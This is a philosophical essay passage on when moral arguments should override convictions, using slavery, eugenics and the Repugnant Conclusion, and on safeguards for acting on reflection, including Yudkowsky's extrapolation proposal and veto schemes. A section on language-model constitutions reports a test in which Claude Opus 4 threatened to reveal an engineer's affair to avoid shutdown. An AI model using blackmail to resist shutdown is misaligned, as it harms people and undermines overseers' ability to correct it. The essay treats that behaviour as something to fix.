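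*A self-serving origin.* If the planter had allowed for the influence of his income and lowered his confidence to 50%, the abolitionist's five premises would have reduced it further, to about 29%. Few people today gain much by condemning slavery, so the same correction would hardly lower their confidence. But if we used this test alone, we would have to discount the slaves' views too, as Rawls's condition about personal interest would require. People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion may also fail this test, because they have fairly good lives and the theory they reject would trade lives like theirs for a larger number of worse ones.

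*The victims' testimony.* The planter could simply have asked his slaves what slavery was like. Both he and they were biased, but they knew far more about it, so if he had discounted both sides equally for bias, their better information would have decided the matter. This is the strongest difference between his conviction and the conviction that a minority should not be slaves, since that minority would presumably object to being enslaved. Relying on testimony assumes that the victims' objections count, which some planters denied, and that there are victims who can speak. In the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the ninety extra people would presumably be glad to exist and the ten would complain about the levelling, so listening to them all would not settle the question.

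*Survival under scrutiny.* Defenders of slavery wrote long books answering its critics, so the planter's heirs could say that their view had survived scrutiny. But slavery's defenders also limited that scrutiny. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. Knight thinks people should look for experiences that could offset the biases of their upbringing, and suggests that a middle-class white man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. By that standard, a planter who had read every pamphlet but never listened to a slave had not tested his view very hard. Even thorough scrutiny can't guarantee the right result, since a perfectly coherent Caligula would pass it. The debate over the Repugnant Conclusion also shows that opposite convictions can both survive decades of scrutiny.

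The planter could have applied all four tests without first knowing that slavery was wrong. He would have had to admit awkward facts about his income and his sources, and he might have found excuses for them. But 99% confidence in a conviction that does badly on all four tests isn't justified, and people can discover this about their own convictions too.

McPherson's example is the belief, which most people still hold, that drinking a glass of milk isn't wrong. Critics of animal farming argue that it causes enormous suffering without good enough reason, and that people shouldn't buy what such a practice produces. A milk drinker could answer that they are more certain that drinking milk isn't wrong than they are of these premises. McPherson thinks this answer is much weaker than Moore's answer to the sceptic. The milk drinker also does poorly on the tests that the planter failed. They benefit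 from the practice, so do most people who agree with them, and the animals can't testify. This doesn't prove the milk drinker wrong, but it is a reason for them to answer the argument instead of relying on how obvious their view seems.

### The case for accepting and the case for refusing

R. M. Hare, J. J. C. Smart and several others have held that when a good theory conflicts with our moral intuitions, we should reject the intuitions. One good reason for this is that if firm convictions always defeat arguments, reflection can correct only the beliefs that people were already willing to give up. McPherson warns that philosophers would then spend their time justifying what everyone already accepts. Arguments can also inform people of something they hadn't considered when they formed their convictions. Someone who has worked through the additions and levellings knows that avoiding the Repugnant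 Conclusion means accepting some other strange claim. They may still find the conclusion just as repugnant, but they have learned that they can't keep everything they believe, and their most vivid intuition isn't necessarily the most likely to be true.

W. D. Ross took the opposite view. *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston 2010) quotes his remark that giving up what we see to be right because of a theory would be like denying that something is beautiful because it doesn't meet a theory's conditions for beauty. An equally good argument supports him. The premises of a moral argument are convictions too. The claim that adding happy people can't make the world worse has no better source than the claim that a vast population with almost nothing is worse than a small one with a great deal, and people have usually spent less time thinking about the first. A premise may seem obvious only because nobody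 has yet noticed what it implies, in which case the monstrous verdict is its first real test. Long arguments also have many steps at which a mistake can go unnoticed. An educated person in 1925 would have been right to reject the sterilisation of people against their will, even without being able to say what was wrong with the eugenicists' premises.

So the planter would have done better to accept the argument, and the person in 1925 to refuse. Their situations could have felt the same to them, since each had a strong conviction and a respectable argument against it that they couldn't immediately answer. The tests that count against the planter would have helped the person in 1925, because supporters of eugenics flattered themselves and seldom listened to the people they wanted to sterilise. These tests help less with the Repugnant Conclusion, where the evidence of bias is weaker and nobody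 has been harmed. Someone who has considered both arguments there may reasonably end up near 50%, and two such people may still lean in different directions.

Eggleston tries to reduce the number of these conflicts. He thinks a theory can fit with an intuition in two ways, by implying that the intuition is true or by implying that it is good for the person to have it. Utilitarianism implies that punishing an innocent person could occasionally be right, which most people firmly reject. But if people who are horrified by such punishments generally do more good than people who aren't, utilitarianism also implies that they should remain horrified. On Eggleston's view this counts in the theory's favour, so a person could accept utilitarianism without losing an intuition they value.

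This makes it easier to accept a theory with unwelcome implications, but doesn't change them. If a process concluded that a society may enslave a small minority, and added that people do well to be horrified by the idea, the minority's safety would still depend on whether the society acted on the conclusion or on the horror.

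## Limits on the authority given to reflection

A society that came to believe, through reflection, that it was permissible to enslave a small minority would still have to decide whether to do it. Acting on a conclusion requires more confidence than believing it, because acting on a false conclusion can do much more harm than ignoring a true one.

Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, acting on a verdict does an amount of good *G* if the verdict is true and an amount of harm *L* if it is false. A person with confidence *p* in the verdict should expect acting to do more good than harm only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

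*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

An official in 1925 might have been 70% sure that forced sterilisation was right, but thought that wrongly sterilising someone would be nine times as bad as wrongly leaving them alone. He would have needed 90% confidence to act, so he would have had good reason to sterilise nobody even though he thought sterilisation was probably right.

The same formula can support acting on a verdict that a person doesn't believe. Someone in 1750 might have been only 20% confident that slavery was wrong, but thought that wrongly keeping slaves would be nine times as bad as needlessly freeing them. The threshold for freeing the slaves is then 10%, so this person should have freed them. Caution doesn't always favour leaving things as they are. But the result depends on how a person compares the two harms, and a planter would have compared them differently.

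Someone who acts on every moral conclusion that convinces them also has little ground to object when a convinced eugenicist does the same. Yudkowsky separates belief from action. He would let the result of his procedure for extrapolating humanity's wishes reshape the world, but he says it would have no moral authority, so nobody would be obliged to agree with it. He also says he would refuse to help people do some things even if their extrapolated wishes clearly favoured doing them.

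People can therefore let reflection change their beliefs freely and still limit what it can make them do.

### A fixed list of prohibitions

The simplest limit is a list of things that nobody may do, whatever reflection concludes. If slavery is on the list, enslaving the minority is still forbidden even when nobody can find the mistake in the argument for it.

But the list of prohibitions would contain the mistakes of whoever wrote it. The US Constitution of 1787 prohibited Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prohibited amending that rule before then. Even a prohibition that sounds harmless can protect slavery. The Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking a person's property without due process of law. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Supreme Court relied partly on this to rule that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories, as it had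 tried to do in the Missouri Compromise.

For this reason, Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into his procedure. He predicts that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each right had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce their own bill of rights, and he expects people to say afterwards that those rights should never have depended on a vote.

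An expiry date limits the harm a mistaken prohibition can do. The US Constitution temporarily prohibited Congress from banning the import of slaves. Congress's ban took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed, so the prohibition delayed it by at most twenty years. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states from later amendments, but too few states ratified it. However, if prohibitions expired, a prohibition on slavery would also lapse unless people renewed it.

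### Approval at every step

People could instead approve each step of reflection before taking the next. Yudkowsky recommends something similar between friends. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't act on what a friend would want after reflection if the friend wouldn't readily agree to it now. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. His reason is that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere for other people's good.

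Requiring approval at every step would stop a process that jumped straight from ordinary moral views to the verdict that a minority may be enslaved. It works less well against gradual change, because small errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of an unnoticed error, a hundred steps will all be free of such errors only 37% of the time. A second reviewer who caught half of the remaining errors would raise this to 61%. To reach 95%, the chance of an unnoticed error would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000 per step.

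This calculation assumes that errors are permanent. Suppose instead that once the views contain an error, each later step has a 10% chance of correcting it. The chance that the views are wrong then settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. Being able to correct old errors can therefore help more than checking new steps twice. But some errors make themselves harder to correct. If a society decides at step ten that slaves' testimony doesn't count, it is less likely to discover at step fifty that it was wrong about slavery.

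Whether this safeguard would have blocked abolition depends on who had to approve each step. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 was a small step that a legislature could accept. It freed nobody who was already a slave, and let masters keep children born to slaves afterwards as servants until they were 28. But a planter who could veto each step could have seen where such laws were leading and refused the first one.

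### Approval of the final result

Someone can approve or reject the result of reflection without judging every step that led to it. In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted and answer only yes or no. He worries, for example, that most people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and might then allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. The judge could reject this outcome without having to explain what had gone wrong.

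Yudkowsky is wary of giving people today a veto over the future. He imagines showing Americans in 1800 the America of 2000. The abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would be disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He expects any much better future to contain something that would horrify people today.

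A final judge from 1800 who had to accept or reject the whole of the year 2000 might have rejected it because of interracial marriage, and so prevented the end of slavery. Letting the judge accept some parts and reject others would solve this problem, but Yudkowsky objects that whoever edits the result in detail has taken over the world. He would let the people who build the machine shut it off but not control what it does.

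Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who value glorious death in battle. If they inspect the result of their procedure, they may be horrified that nobody in the future dies gloriously, and override it. If they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a fatal fault in the machine. One suggestion is to let a single person inspect the result and send out only a 1 or a 0. To stop any other information getting out, that person might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

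Even a one-word answer gives the builders a lot of control if they can keep changing the procedure until the judge says yes. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the builders about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), while choosing among sixteen gives them 4 bits. According to Arbital, the first result to pass after many failures would probably be one whose flaws were all hidden.

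Suppose that half of the procedures people might try lead to terrible results. The judge rejects four-fifths of the terrible results, but also rejects half of the good ones because they are shocking. In one attempt, the judge has a 10% chance of approving a terrible result, a 25% chance of approving a good one, and a 65% chance of approving nothing. If people can make up to three independent attempts, stopping at the first approval, the chance of ending up with a terrible result rises to about 21%. If they keep trying until something passes, the chance is 10/35, or about 29%. Limiting the attempts makes a terrible result less likely, but it also makes people more likely to get no improvement.

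### Separate runs that must agree

A fourth safeguard is to run the process several times from different starting points and act only on verdicts that every run produces. If one run produced the verdict about the minority because of the order in which it processed certain arguments, runs with a different order would probably produce a different verdict, and nobody would act on the first one.

The table assumes that each run has an independent 10% chance of returning a particular monstrous verdict and an 80% chance of returning a particular good correction.

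| Runs that must agree | All return the monstrous verdict | All return the good correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 1% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Going from one run to three makes the monstrous verdict a hundred times less likely and loses just over a third of the good corrections. This trade-off looks excellent if the runs are independent. But if there is a 5% chance that they all share a fault that leads to the monstrous verdict, the risk of that verdict never falls below 5%, however many runs there are. Five runs that all started from the views of planters in 1750 could easily have agreed that slavery is permissible.

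People might also be tempted to adjust the runs until their results agree. Yudkowsky would let the builders try a few versions of his procedure to find one in which people's wishes cohere, varying only how far it extrapolates and which of two orders it follows. If none worked, he would conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and stop.

Starting one run from the planters' views and another from the slaves' views would have made the runs less likely to share a fault. But if only the slaves' run condemned slavery, slavery would have continued, because the rule treats existing practices as acceptable until every run condemns them. We could reverse the rule so that a practice may continue only if every run permits it. Slavery would then have ended as soon as one run condemned it, but religious toleration would also have ended if a run that started from the views of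 zealots condemned it. So even if we require agreement, we still have to decide what should happen when the runs disagree.

### Delay and reversible action

Someone who doubts a verdict can also wait, or do only what they could later undo. This caution would have stopped forced sterilisation in 1925, since surgeons couldn't have reversed the operations once eugenics lost its appeal.

The most ambitious version of this idea is the "long reflection", which Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, gives the Global Priorities Institute's description of it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. It would come before any immensely important and irreversible decision, such as whether to spread to the stars. Ord thinks humanity should first make itself safe from extinction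 and similar catastrophes, then reflect, and only then try to achieve its full potential. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, cites estimates of its length ranging from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill).

MacAskill has since described a related goal, "viatopia", in a passage quoted in *peterbarnett's Shortform*. He compares it to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open before they know what they want to do with their life.

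Robin Hanson, an economist, objects that society changes irreversibly all the time. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post, quotes his argument that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take something like a world government. People would also get used to a static society, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal, and it might last forever.

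One commenter on the post replies that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it prevented changes that are irreversible even in principle. Another commenter answers that if we ignore how hard a change would be to undo, perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible, and the rule would prevent very little. The rule may prevent too much if it does take that difficulty into account. A third commenter doubts that any society would fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then spend the next thousand years forbidding treatments that let people live past 120.

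Critics also question the order of the stages. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that people might later regret choices they made to reach the long reflection, and that some political reforms and changes to human nature may be permanent. EA Forum's *Long reflection* raises the objection that making humanity safer often means giving up some of its moral options, so safety can't just come first and reflection second. The post about Hanson still favors a long reflection, even one that might never end, over extinction or a severe corruption of human values. But a commenter notes that Ord's version would begin only after humanity had dealt with most such dangers, so it could hardly protect people from them.

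*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. The history of emancipation gives this concern some support. Much of what people learned about free labour in the Caribbean came from seeing what freed people did, which debate alone could not have shown.

Delaying abolition while people reflected would have been disastrous for slaves. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade "gradually", but Parliament did not ban it until 1807, and British ships carried several hundred thousand more people into slavery between those votes. A rule allowing only reversible actions would have done less damage, because it would have permitted emancipation, which a government can reverse. France freed the slaves in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. But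 the French case also shows the danger of keeping a good correction reversible. Keeping slavery during further reflection was also irreversible for anyone who died a slave in that time.

### Revising the principles of language models

AI developers already face a version of this problem. Some train large language models, computer systems that learn to produce text, to follow a written "constitution" of principles. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) criticizes developers for treating these principles as fixed. He proposes revising them by wide reflective equilibrium, starting from a draft based on expert advice, public opinion and documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He also suggests an automatic inconsistency score that would prompt a review under human oversight. He reports no experiment that tests the proposal.

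Brophy thinks the designers would do the reflecting, because the model doesn't have moral beliefs. They would also have to decide which verdicts to adopt. One of his examples is a test in which the model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. This behaviour conflicts with a principle against causing harm. The designers could remove the conflict by changing the behaviour or by weakening the principle, and either would improve the score. Almost everyone would change the behaviour, because they trust the principle more. The choice would be harder if people disagreed about the principle.

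Brophy worries that a single constitution may reflect only its developers' values. He suggests writing several for different cultures, and perhaps using democratic deliberation to choose between them. That would spread the authority more widely, but someone would still have to decide who takes part and what happens when participants disagree.

### Who should hold a veto?

If everyone affected had held a veto over abolition, the planters would have blocked it, whereas a veto over slavery would have let the slaves end it at once. So whether a veto is fair depends on what people may block as well as on who holds it.

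Arbital describes a veto for people who helped build the machine. In its example, 90% of humanity would allow people to own artificial beings as slaves, even after extrapolation. The contributors' own extrapolated wishes could only accept or reject this result. If they rejected it, the machine would try again, leaving out whatever part of people's wishes would disregard others if it had unchecked power. If they rejected the second result too, the machine would shut down. This could protect the artificial beings, but it relies on the contributors being better than everyone else. In 1750, a veto for those who had contributed most to Britain's largest projects would have given planters and slave traders considerable power.

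A commenter on Arbital's page doubts there is an obvious way to divide influence. Some people would give equal weight to everyone alive, while others would include everyone who has ever lived, or give more weight to those who already have power.

One of Yudkowsky's correspondents suggests a narrower veto, under which a minority can't control other people but can refuse what others want to do to them. Yudkowsky replies that building in this veto would also be a moral choice made on humanity's behalf, one that people could not easily undo. A society that makes decisions together can later give each person control over their own life, but people may never agree to give up that control once they have it. He is also unsure whether people should always need consent to affect someone else.

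His last worry is justified if the veto covers every effect on a person, since such a veto would let a murderer refuse prison. The worry is weaker if the veto covers only being killed, enslaved or permanently injured for other people's benefit. That veto would have stopped Carrie Buck's sterilisation, and it would protect the minority. It would not have stopped abolition, because emancipation took money and status from the planters but didn't enslave them. The planters would have demanded the same protection for their property, so the veto does rely on a moral distinction between losing one's freedom and losing one's power over someone else. A society in 1750 might have refused to make that distinction.

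A veto limited in this way also gives people less opportunity to make threats. Arbital describes a danger that Thomas Cederborg noticed in moral parliaments where bargaining starts from a lottery that gives each person an equal chance of deciding everything. Suppose that one person in a hundred wants to create a hell for everyone else, that the others would all create a heaven, and that the hell would be 100 times as bad as the heaven would be good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of the others. Since that is worse than getting nothing, they might give up nearly everything to avoid the lottery. If everyone could refuse to be put in the hell, the threat would be worthless.

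Infants, animals and future generations can't use the veto themselves, so someone would have to use it for them. The eugenicists claimed to speak for future generations when they argued for sterilising Carrie Buck. A representative should therefore be able to block serious harm to those they represent, but not authorise such harm to anyone else.
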